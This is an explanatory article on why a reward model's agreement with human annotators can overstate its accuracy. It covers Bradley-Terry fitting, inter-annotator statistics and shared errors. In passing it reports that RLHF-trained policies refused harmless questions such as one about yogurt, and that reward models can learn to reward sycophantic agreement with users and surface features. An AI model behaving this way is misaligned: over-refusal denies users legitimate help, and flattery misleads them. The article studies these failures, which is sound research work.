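# When human agreement with a reward model is weak evidence that the reward model is right

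## What a reward model's agreement rate measures

A reward model is an AI model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which should be higher for responses that people like better. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method used to train ChatGPT. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, so developers collect human choices between answers, fit a reward model to those choices, and train a language model to produce answers that score well.

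Everything the language model learns at that stage comes through the scores, so developers need to know whether the scores are good. They usually check the agreement rate, which is the share of test comparisons in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response a person picked. Published work often calls this figure "accuracy", but a reward model with 75% accuracy may not be right three times in four. Whether it is depends on who picked the responses, why they picked them, and what the developer means by "right".

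### From human choices to a score

An annotator, usually a paid contractor, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the one they prefer. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the common formats for recording this judgment: a win, a loss or a tie, or a graded scale for how much better one response is. Even when annotators give grades, the most common practice is to keep only which response won, according to Lambert (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. This produces a preference pair, with one response marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". These labels are relative, so both responses may be wrong. Lambert points out that the chosen response is often not a correct answer, only a better one than the alternative.

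Suppose a prompt asks how long a train journey takes if the train leaves at 09:50 and arrives at 14:15. Response A gives the correct time, 4 hours 25 minutes, in a single line. Response B shows its working under neat headings and ends with the wrong time, 5 hours 25 minutes, in bold. An annotator with forty more pairs to get through picks B, and the dataset records B as the chosen response.

The standard way to fit a reward model to such pairs is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking things from paired comparisons. It turns the two scores, r(A) and r(B), into a probability that a person prefers B:

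P(B preferred to A) = e^r(B) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(B) − r(A)))

If the reward model scores B at 1.2 and A at 0.4, the difference is 0.8, which gives a probability of 0.69 that the annotator picks B. The penalty for the pair, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. The annotator picked B, so the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the annotator had picked A, it would have been −ln 0.31, or 1.17. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average loss over all pairs, so this pair pushes B's score up and A's score down. The calculation doesn't use the arithmetic of train times. It also depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to both changes nothing, and a score is meaningful only in comparison with the score of another response to the same prompt.

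*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions behind this simple model of human preferences: preferences are transitive (whoever prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z), a single number captures them, only the difference between scores matters, and it doesn't matter which annotator did the labelling. These assumptions often fail in practice. If annotators split 60 to 40 on a pair, the best-fitting score difference is about 0.41, whether every annotator was nearly undecided or two camps held firm and opposite views.

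To measure the agreement rate, developers hold some pairs back from training. They score both responses in each held-out pair with the reward model, count a win whenever the chosen response scores higher, and divide the wins by the number of pairs. If the train question were among the held-out pairs, it would count as a win, since the chosen response scored 1.2 and the other scored 0.4. A lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 5. Random guessing would average 50%.

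That win shows the gap between the agreement rate and true accuracy, which is the share of pairs on which a rater picks the response that is actually better by the stated standard. The formal definition hides this gap. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) defines "ranking accuracy" over examples in which the preferred response has the higher ground-truth reward, meaning the reward that exactly captures what the developer wants. In practice nobody has that reward, so human labels take its place, and the same formula then measures agreement with those labels.

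*DualEval* (2026) scored two reward models against human votes on 376 general prompts. A proprietary model agreed with the voters on 74.2% of pairs and a public one on 59.6%. With 376 pairs, the margin of error is about 4 or 5 percentage points either way, so the first model clearly predicts these voters better. The test left out ties, which probably raises both agreement rates, because close calls are the hardest to predict.

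### How the scores steer a policy

The policy is the language model that developers train or steer with a reward model's scores. The simplest way to steer it is best-of-n, which leaves the policy itself unchanged. The policy writes n responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the top score.

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make responses with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely. This cycle repeats, often thousands of times. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The procedure raises the expected score. As Shang and colleagues put it, the procedure rests on the premise that ground-truth reward rises with the score.

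The premise can fail in ordinary ways. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes policies trained to balance helpfulness against harmlessness. When training strongly favoured harmlessness, the policies refused to answer harmless questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training rewarded those refusals, but a second reward model that was not used in training penalised them.

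### Four claims behind "the reward model is right"

Someone who calls a reward model right may be making any of four claims:

1. It predicts the choices of these annotators.
2. It predicts the choices of other people, or of better-informed ones.
3. It tracks quality by a stated standard, such as factual correctness.
4. It trains a good policy.

Agreement on held-out pairs is direct evidence that the reward model predicts these annotators' choices, because the test samples those choices. The test only needs enough pairs, drawn the same way as the pairs the developer cares about.

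Extending the claim to other people, for example by saying that a railway clerk would have picked response A, assumes that those people would have chosen as the annotators did. Lambert notes that professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular language models, and says it is an open question whether these workers follow their instructions or their own values.

An agreement rate is even further from measuring quality by a stated standard. To measure that, the annotators' choices must follow the standard, and the reward model must match those choices for reasons related to the standard. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) use measurement theory's distinction between reliability, which is the consistency of a measurement, and validity, which is whether it captures what it is meant to capture. A thermometer stuck at one reading is consistent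 but doesn't measure temperature. They tested seven AI judges, which are language models that grade text on instruction and are similar to reward models, with small edits to scientific claims. Human annotators confirmed which edits made a scientific statement claim more than its evidence supported. The judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the edits that should have made no difference, but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it.

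A reward model can also give the right label for a poor reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) looked at reward models that write a critique before naming the better response, and compared their critiques with human ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model, gave the right label with a flawed critique 26% of the time, and a small specialised reward model did so 44% of the time. All of these cases would count as successes in an agreement rate. The percentages are rough because Gemini 2.5 Pro made the comparisons, including those of its own critiques, and a critique can differ from a human's without being wrong.

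A reward model can train a good policy only if its scores are accurate on the responses the policy will produce, above all the highest-scoring ones. Suppose 1% of the policy's responses have a fault that the reward model overrates so badly that they outscore every response without it. About 2% of randomly drawn pairs contain exactly one such response, so the fault can lower the agreement rate by at most 2 percentage points. But best-of-n sampling with n = 64 shows users the highest-scoring of 64 responses. The chance that at least one of them has the fault is 1 − 0.99^64, or 47%, so nearly half of the responses users see would be faulty. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) calls good benchmark accuracy a prerequisite for strong RLHF training but not a sufficient condition.

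### When agreement is weak evidence

A result is weak evidence for a claim if it would be about as likely were the claim false. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence as the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if a rival explanation is true. Multiplying the claim's prior odds by this ratio gives its updated odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

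Take a reward model that agrees with annotators on 750 of 1,000 ordinary pairs. The developer hopes that it tracks quality. The rival explanation is that it tracks surface features, the properties a reader can see without checking the content: length, lists, bold text, a confident tone. On ordinary pairs the better response is often the better-looking one too, so the two explanations forecast nearly the same figure. Say that "tracks quality" predicts 76% agreement and "tracks surface features" predicts 74%. Then:

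Likelihood ratio = (0.76/0.74)^750 × (0.24/0.26)^250 ≈ 0.99

The developer learned nothing about the question from the test. The 74% is an assumption, but a plausible one. Chen and colleagues built a predictor that uses only surface form, and it matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set of chat comparisons.

More pairs may not help, because nobody knows to within a point what agreement rate each hypothesis predicts. If the predictions were exactly 76% and 74%, ten thousand pairs would separate them decisively. But suppose "tracks quality" could mean any rate from 70% to 82%, and "tracks surface features" any rate from 68% to 80%, with all rates in each range equally likely. Then an observed rate well inside the overlap leaves the likelihood ratio at about 1, however large the test set is.

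Conflict pairs, in which the response that looks better is worse, help distinguish a reward model that tracks quality from one that tracks surface features. The two answers about the train are an example. Suppose the developer collects 20 conflict pairs, verifies the correct answers, and finds that the reward model gets 14 right. The expected accuracy on these pairs is 70% if the model tracks quality and 30% if it tracks surface features.

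Likelihood ratio = (0.7/0.3)^14 × (0.3/0.7)^6 = (7/3)^8 ≈ 880

For a developer who began at even odds between these two explanations, the twenty pairs should raise the odds that the model tracks quality to 880 to 1, a shift that a thousand pairs could not produce.

However, the ratio of 880 is sensitive to its inputs. If the forecasts were 60% and 40% instead of 70% and 30%, the same 14 out of 20 would give a ratio of only about 26. If 12 were right under the original forecasts, the ratio would be about 30. The calculation also assumes the pairs are independent, but 20 pairs made by rewording five prompts four times each may carry little more information than five pairs.

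### Why developers use it anyway

The agreement rate takes little time and compute to measure. A developer who already has preference data can set some aside and score a reward model on it in minutes, whereas testing the model by training a policy on it requires a full training run for each candidate. Malik and colleagues benchmarked over a hundred reward models but ran reinforcement learning with 17. Measuring the rate also requires only people's choices, not access to the truth, which Shang and colleagues name as a main reason for its adoption.

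The agreement rate is also strong evidence about whether the reward model has learned anything at all. Evidence is weak or strong only relative to a rival hypothesis. If the rival is that the model guesses and agrees with humans 50% of the time, then 750 agreements in 1,000 favour the hypothesis that it tracks quality by a factor of more than 10^56. A result of 520 would count against that hypothesis about as strongly. The agreement rate is therefore a very good way to filter out reward models that do not work at all, and developers discard many of these.

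For some tasks, too, the scores miss little because there is little to measure beyond preference. Lambert sets two short poems about an optimistic goldfish side by side and asks which is better. No expert panel or mechanical check can settle that. If the aim is to write poems that people like, much of a reward model's job is to predict which ones they like, and a model that can't is unlikely to be useful. On the train question, by contrast, a low agreement rate could mean that the reward model is bad, or that it is good and annotators marked it down for preferring the right answer.

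## Measuring how far annotators agree with each other

In the train example, one annotator picked the response with the wrong journey time. An annotator who did the subtraction would have picked the other response, and the reward model would then have disagreed with the human label instead of matching it. Because an agreement rate depends on who labeled the pairs, the first step is to measure how often two annotators give the same label.

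### Raw agreement and agreement beyond chance

The developer gives the same pairs of responses to several annotators, who work separately and see the two responses in random order. Raw inter-annotator agreement is the share of cases in which two annotators of the same pair picked the same response. When three annotators split two to one, only one of the three pairings of annotators agrees, so agreement on that pair of responses is 33%.

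Two people tossing coins would still agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for two annotators, removes the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is how often the two annotators would agree if they assigned labels at random but each used every label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for agreement below chance.

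Suppose two annotators compare model X's answers with model Y's on 100 prompts. Here are two ways it could turn out:

| | X and Y evenly matched | X much stronger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both pick X | 40 | 78 |
| Only annotator 1 picks X | 10 | 10 |
| Only annotator 2 picks X | 10 | 10 |
| Both pick Y | 40 | 2 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 78.9% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.05 |

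With evenly matched models, each annotator picks X half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.60. With a much stronger X, each annotator picks X 88% of the time. Chance agreement rises to 0.88² + 0.12² = 0.789, and kappa falls to (0.80 − 0.789)/(1 − 0.789) = 0.05. Both annotators usually prefer X, but they hardly agree on which prompts are the exceptions.

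That low kappa also depends on how the developer records the labels. If the developer records which side of the screen won, rather than which model won, and the sides were random, each label comes up about half the time. Chance agreement drops back to 50%, and the same judgments give a kappa of about 0.60. Both figures are correct, but readers can't compare two published kappas without knowing what the labels were. In an extreme case in *PairPref* (2026), two annotators agreed on 99.5% of 200 judgments and had a kappa of 0.000. This happens when one annotator gives every item the same label and the other departs from it once.

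Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha is interpreted like kappa, and its values for the two columns above are 0.60 and 0.06. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) explains that alpha has the advantage of handling more than two annotators, missing labels and graded scales. Skewed labels cause the same problem for alpha as for kappa. In *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a study of how language-processing papers report their annotation, human coders agreed 79.2% of the time with an average alpha of 0.585, and some categories had high raw agreement but low alpha because one label dominated.

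Raw rates also depend on the number of options. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), authors and annotators choosing the best of four summaries agreed 38% of the time. Chance agreement is 25%, so the chance-corrected figure is about 0.17, equivalent to 59% agreement on a two-way choice. Allowing ties has a similar effect. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three annotators compared 400 pairs of generated images. When two annotators both chose an image, they agreed 83.8% of the time. With ties counted as a third label, Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure for several annotators, was 0.49.

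### Published figures

Three early papers supply the numbers that people still cite. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, worked on summaries of Reddit posts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a chat assistant at Anthropic. Their figures describe different groups of people:

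| Source | People compared | Raw agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Annotators with each other, on the training data | 72% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Annotators with researchers | 77% ± 2 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with each other | 73% ± 4 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Annotators who labelled the training data | 72.6% ± 1.5 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | A separate group who did not | 77.3% ± 1.3 |
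| Bai and colleagues | Researchers with crowdworkers | about 63% |

The Anthropic figure is lower partly because of how the company hired. Bai and colleagues picked crowdworkers for the quality of their writing and did not filter them by agreement, while Stiennon and colleagues trained annotators to agree with the researchers and dismissed the weakest. The 63% also comes from only about 320 comparisons, so its margin of error is about 5 points either way, and Bai and colleagues suspected the sample was poor. Screening does not fully explain the differences in agreement, since the separate InstructGPT group skipped the screening test and agreed with each other more than the screened group did.

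Agreement depends at least as much on which pairs are compared as on who compares them. In Stiennon et al., researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, about 80% on the easiest, and about 95% on those they had discussed.

Recent figures vary just as widely. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) reports about 80% agreement on legal questions, from a double-blind check of 5% of its 1,331 pairs (fewer than 70). In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three people judged 400 pairs of replies in dementia-care conversations and reached an alpha of 0.59. For *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive and agreed 56.0% of the time, with an alpha of 0.118. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that in MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs from general chat, the two experts assigned to each pair gave different verdicts on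 50.1% of pairs, with ties counted as a verdict.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher kappa than these, 0.890 for more than 40,000 pairs. It is so high because of how the labels were filtered, not because it is a weighted kappa, which penalises a three-step disagreement on the scale nine times as heavily as a one-step disagreement. Three to five people labelled each pair. The team then kept the three labels that agreed best and discarded the pair if even those three were far apart. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) used the same procedure on an earlier dataset and published the kappa at each stage: 0.489 for the raw labels, 0.843 after removing outlying labels and widely split pairs, and 0.878 after also removing pairs whose average was zero.

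Such a filter can produce high agreement on its own. If five annotators chose between two options by tossing coins, at least three would always match, so keeping the three that match best would give 100% agreement without anyone reading the text. The effect is smaller with real annotators and a six-grade scale, but a kappa calculated after filtering is still a poor guide to how a new annotator would label a new pair, and the raw 0.489 is a better one.

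### The highest score a perfect reward model could get

Noisy labels limit how well even a perfect reward model can do. Suppose every pair has one right answer and each annotator finds it with probability a, independently of the others. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

A = a² + (1 − a)², so a = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

For InstructGPT's 72.6%, that gives a = (1 + √0.452) / 2 = 0.836, so each annotator is right about 83.6% of the time. A perfect reward model matches an annotator exactly when the annotator is right, so it would also agree with the annotator 83.6% of the time, and the annotator's errors would account for all of the remaining 16.4%. It would agree more often with labels decided by majority vote, because a majority of three annotators is right with probability a³ + 3a²(1 − a), or about 93%, and a majority of five about 97%.

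Inter-annotator agreement is too low a ceiling for a reward model's agreement with annotators, though people often use it as one. Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model agreed with annotators on 66.5% of news summaries, and annotators agreed with each other on 66.9%, which means the model was about as accurate as one annotator. By the formula, those annotators were right about 79% of the time, so a perfect model would have agreed with them about 79% of the time.

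The same reasoning turns an agreement rate into an estimate of true accuracy. If the model is right with probability m, and its errors are independent of the annotators' errors:

Agreement rate = m·a + (1 − m)(1 − a)

Ouyang and colleagues report that their reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by annotators whose labels were in the training data. Solving for m gives (0.724 − 0.164) / (0.836 − 0.164) = 0.83. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the choices made by annotators outside the training group.

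*TripScore* (2025) applies the correction to travel plans, with three possible labels per comparison. Pairwise human agreement of 71.7% implies that annotators are right 83.9% of the time, which raises the model's score from 60.3% to an estimated 68.9%. As a check, the formula predicts that all three annotators should agree on about 59.2% of items, and they agreed on 59.0%. This match is only weak evidence that the annotators' errors are independent, because when three-way splits are rare, the pairwise rate almost entirely determines the unanimous rate whether or not the errors are independent.

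These estimates depend heavily on their assumptions, including that all pairs are equally hard. If instead 45.2% of pairs were so clear that everyone got them right, and the rest were so hard that everyone guessed, annotators would still agree 72.6% of the time (0.452 + 0.548/2). But each annotator would be right only 72.6% of the time, and a perfect reward model would score 72.6%. A majority vote of three would be no more accurate than one annotator, because on the hard pairs the vote would also be right only half the time.

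In Stiennon and colleagues' data, taking the majority of three annotators raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. Agreement would have risen to about 79% if every comparison were equally difficult, and would not have risen if each comparison were either clear or a pure guess. The simple formula was therefore not far off for those summaries, although the margins of error on the researchers' figures are several points wide.

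The more dangerous assumption is that annotators make errors independently. If they tend to be swayed by the same confident tone, they agree more often than their accuracy warrants, and a reward model that has learned the same bias can score above the supposed ceiling.

An accuracy of 16.4% would also give 72.6% agreement, because annotators who are wrong 83.6% of the time agree with each other as often as annotators who are right 83.6% of the time. Choosing the higher accuracy means assuming that the annotators are better than chance, which their agreement cannot show.

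### Two reliable panels with unrelated ratings

*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reports a similar case with real annotators. It used SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries that 16 systems wrote for 100 articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan had a language model rate the same summaries, then measured the correlation of its scores with the expert panel's and with the crowdworker panel's. Correlation is 1 when two sets of scores rise in step and 0 when they are unrelated.

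The model's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers' across the four qualities. A developer would therefore have considered the model decent at rating quality if they had only the expert ratings, but useless if they had only the crowd ratings.

One crowdworker's ratings correlated about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so carelessness doesn't explain the correlation of 0.04. On coherence, the reliability of the panel's average was 0.83 for the crowdworkers and 0.79 for the experts, where 1 means no noise, so correcting for noise would barely change that correlation. A weak judge doesn't explain it either, because the experts' ratings predicted the crowd's no better than the model's did. Increasing the model's size 64-fold also raised its correlation with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55, while its correlation with the crowd stayed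 near zero. SummEval was designed to compare summarization systems, but the crowdworkers' scores varied consistently with the article and hardly at all with which system had written the summary.

Reliability would have been a bad way to choose between the panels. The experts' alpha was 0.41 in their first round of rating, below the crowdworkers' 0.49. It rose to 0.71 in the second round, when the experts could see each other's first-round scores.

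That difference in procedure is also the main limit on the result, because we can't tell how much of the gap comes from who the raters were and how much from how they worked. The result also comes from a single dataset, in which raters scored individual summaries rather than choosing between two, and the judges were language models following instructions rather than trained reward models. Narayanan claims only that the two panels are not interchangeable, not that the experts were right. Other data show a similar but less dramatic pattern. Across text-labelling tasks from 14 papers, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that crowdworkers' agreement with a panel of human coders had an average alpha of 0.199, compared with 0.329 for language models.

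A model's consistency doesn't guarantee that its scores are right either. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small language models each scored 300 responses three times. They gave identical scores all three times on 97.3% and 92.3% of responses, but their scores correlated only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average of nine human raters.

### When annotators disagree without being wrong

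The ceiling calculation counts every disagreement as a mistake. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual labels behind two datasets to find out why people had disagreed. Setting aside mild differences, annotators diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and noted the causes, often more than one per pair. Length played a part in 38% of the sampled MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, an ambiguous prompt in 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses in only 14% and 24%. One prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. The two responses were 356 and 53 words long, and it is hard to see how a preference for either could be an error.

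When tastes differ, adding annotators can make the agreement rate misleading. Say 60% of users prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, and a reward model always scores the short one higher. It agrees with a single annotator 60% of the time, with a majority of five 68% of the time, and with a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. The developer then sees a near-perfect score even though 40% of users get the answer they like less.

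The reward model's scores don't reveal when annotators were divided either. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favour one response about as decisively on divided pairs as on agreed ones. A model trained on majority labels from MultiPref gave the response it favoured an average probability of 0.79 when annotators agreed and 0.66 when most of them had called the pair a tie. Training on every individual label instead lowered these averages to 0.67 and 0.58, which brought ties closer to 0.5 but still didn't separate divided pairs from agreed ones.

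People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 cases. They did so in 17 of the 29 cases where their original preference had been slight. With 68% self-agreement, the ceiling formula implies that a reward model that always predicted these people's settled preferences would match about 80% of their labels. The sample is tiny, and the calculation ignores ties and assumes that the participants have settled preferences.

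Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators' ratings often don't reflect genuine preferences. Survey researchers have known for decades that people answer questions on which they have no opinion (a "non-attitude") or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind (a "constructed preference"). In PRISM, a dataset of people rating chatbot replies, one annotator saw the same exchange of "Hello" and a polite greeting three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, 16.7% of ratings moved by more than 30 points out of 100 when the same request was reworded.

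A bigger panel would correct for these inconsistencies only if they cancelled out, and in PluriHarms they did not. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Removing the least consistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, so a more careful panel would have produced different labels.

The evidence is weaker for ordinary preference pairs, because these were ratings on a 100-point scale, which can vary more than a choice between two responses, and the rewording test used only three pairs of equivalent prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably do have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. One response to the train question is clearly better once someone has done the subtraction, but that may never be true of the necklace question.

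### Dropping the pairs that divide people

Many developers remove disagreement from their data. Bai and colleagues kept only comparisons in which the crowdworker expressed more than the weakest available preference. HelpSteer2-Preference removed 10% of tasks because the labels were too far apart, and excluded the 22% of samples whose labels averaged zero.

Filtering out pairs that divide annotators makes the reward model look more accurate on a test set. Suppose it matches the label on 85% of clear pairs and 55% of divided ones, and 30% of pairs are divided. The same model then has an agreement rate of 76% on all pairs and 85% after filtering. The filtered figure fairly measures whether the model gets clear cases right, but it doesn't show how the model handles close calls, and a policy in training will produce many of those.

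The evidence is mixed on whether to remove doubtful labels from training data. Stiennon and colleagues found that filtering generally made their reward models less accurate, and that even low-confidence labels were worth keeping. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, found the opposite for the worst labels in Anthropic's chat data. They ranked pairs by how strongly ten reward models, on average, supported the human label. Training only on the 20% of pairs with the least support produced a reward model that did worse than guessing, and flipping those labels improved it. But because the researchers used reward models to identify bad labels, a minority taste could look just like a mistake. GPT-4, which they used as a check, might well favor the majority's taste too.

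Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested how annotator agreement in the training data affects a reward model's accuracy. They drew four training sets of 2,000 pairs from Stiennon and colleagues' summary comparisons: the pairs with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a balanced spread, and a random sample. They trained a reward model on each set and tested all four models on 1,267 other pairs. The balanced set produced the most accurate model and the low-agreement set clearly the least accurate, as one would expect when the labels are close to random.

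They also compared the models' scores with SummEval's expert ratings, using a rank correlation, and here no set won outright:

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Balanced spread | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

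The model trained on the balanced set had the highest held-out agreement, so a developer choosing by agreement rate would have picked it, even though it tracked factual consistency less than half as well as the model trained on the high-agreement set. The model trained on the random sample ranked first or second on every quality, which is a decent argument for not filtering. However, this is one task with small training sets, and Gooding and Mansoor note that their random and balanced sets were very similar.

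Whatever data developers decide to drop, they can easily store each person's label beside the combined one, but few do. *Whose Gold?* describes preference datasets with several labels per pair and a record of who gave each as scarce. When Narayanan audited 13 resources for validating AI judges, only SummEval allowed an item-by-item comparison of two panels. If a dataset keeps only the majority vote, nobody can later check whether annotators in the minority made mistakes or held a different view.

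## Calculating how shared errors raise the agreement rate

An agreement rate is easy to convert into an estimate of true accuracy if the annotators and the reward model make their mistakes independently. Their mistakes were not independent in the train example, where both favoured the wrong journey time and the test counted this as a success. When this happens often, the agreement rate can be well above the model's true accuracy.

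### The formula for two-way choices

On a two-way choice, two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. Let a be the annotators' accuracy, m the reward model's accuracy, and J the share of pairs on which both are wrong. Annotators are wrong on 1 − a of the pairs and the model on 1 − m. Adding these counts the pairs in J twice, so both are right on 1 − (1 − a) − (1 − m) + J of the pairs. Adding the pairs on which both are wrong gives:

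Agreement rate = 1 − (1 − a) − (1 − m) + 2J

Wu, Lawhern and colleagues (2018), in *Agreement Rate Initialized Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Ensemble Classifier Aggregation*, use this identity to estimate how accurate several classifiers are without knowing the right answers. If errors are independent, J is simply (1 − a)(1 − m). Otherwise J also depends on the error correlation r, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 when both raters make exactly the same ones:

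Agreement rate = am + (1 − a)(1 − m) + 2r√(a(1 − a)m(1 − m))

The first two terms are the agreement that independent errors would produce, and the last term is what shared errors add.

Suppose annotators are right on 80% of pairs, and a developer tests two reward models. One is right on 70% of pairs and its errors correlate with the annotators' at 0.5. The other is right on 85% and its errors are independent of theirs. Out of 1,000 pairs:

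| | 70% accurate, r = 0.5 | 85% accurate, r = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 652 | 680 |
| Both wrong | 152 | 30 |
| Only the annotator right | 148 | 120 |
| Only the model right | 48 | 170 |
| Agreement rate | 80% | 71% |

A developer who chose by agreement rate would pick the model that is wrong twice as often. The better model has a lower agreement rate mainly because it is right on 170 pairs where the annotator is wrong, and each of those pairs counts as a disagreement.

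A correlation of about 0.25 is enough for the 70% model to match the 85% model's agreement rate of 71%. The order reverses only because the two models share the annotators' errors to different degrees. If the 85% model's errors also correlated with the annotators' at 0.5, it would agree with them 85% of the time and rank above the 70% model. Agreement rates are therefore safer for comparing models that a developer trained in the same way on the same data, because those models probably share the annotators' errors to a similar degree.

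*Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) contains a handy rearrangement of the identity:

True accuracy − agreement rate = (1 − a) − 2J

The agreement rate overstates accuracy when the model shares more than half of the annotators' errors. The 70% model shares 152 of their 200 errors, so its agreement rate is 10 points too high. The 85% model shares only 30, so its rate is 14 points too low.

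### The range of accuracy that an agreement rate allows

A developer who knows the annotators' accuracy but not the correlation can still put limits on the model's accuracy. Pairs on which both are right or both are wrong affect a and m equally, so any difference between a and m comes from the disagreements, which make up 1 − A of the pairs when the agreement rate is A. If the model is wrong on every disagreement, m = a − (1 − A), and if it is right on every one, m = a + (1 − A). So m lies within 1 − A of a. The upper limit is a little tighter when A is below a, because annotators then make too few errors to be wrong on every disagreement.

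For annotators who are right 80% of the time:

| Agreement rate | Lowest possible m | Highest possible m | m if errors are independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 71% | 51% | 91% | 85% |
| 80% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 70% | 90% | impossible |
| 100% | 80% | 80% | impossible |

Even perfect agreement shows only that the model is as good as its annotators, since it must make all of their mistakes.

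In the last column, the 70% model has an agreement rate of 80%. A developer who assumed independent errors would conclude that this model is never wrong. Higher rates are impossible under that assumption, because even a perfect model would agree with the annotators only 80% of the time. An agreement rate well above the annotators' accuracy is therefore proof of shared errors, provided the developer measured that accuracy against the right answers and didn't infer it from how often annotators agree with each other.

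### Where shared errors come from

Training is the most direct cause of shared errors, because a reward model learns to predict its annotators' choices, including their consistent mistakes. Suppose annotators pick the wrong response on 60% of pairs of a certain kind. The best-fitting scores then favour the wrong response, so the model gets every such pair wrong. It agrees with the annotators on 60% of these pairs, while a model that was always right would agree on 40%.

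Two theoretical papers describe this process. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers a temporary change in annotators' state that raises their chance of choosing a response from 0.50 to 0.53. The fitted score difference rises from 0 to only 0.12, but if the shift recurs across a whole class of prompts, one kind of response gains a steady advantage. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that if annotators favour responses that endorse the user's view, a reward model can learn to reward agreeing with the user, even from data that covers both sides of an issue. The proof assumes unlimited data and a very flexible model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) links reward models' reliance on surface features to patterns in their training data.

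The InstructGPT figures give a rough measure of this effect. InstructGPT's reward models were 2.8 percentage points more accurate at predicting the labels of annotators whose data they had trained on than those of other annotators. This suggests that the models had learned some habits specific to the first group, whether errors or tastes. But the gap doesn't reflect errors that nearly all annotators make, because the other annotators would make them too.

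Common guidelines can also mislead everyone who follows them, for instance by leaving out a rule that matters. The evidence for this is indirect and comes from AI judges. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave identical grading criteria to three language models and to Jev, an AI model that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of their 252 verdicts, compared with 50.3% expected if errors were independent. One possible reason is that the human raters had followed conventions missing from the criteria. Another is shared training data, and the experiment can't separate the two.

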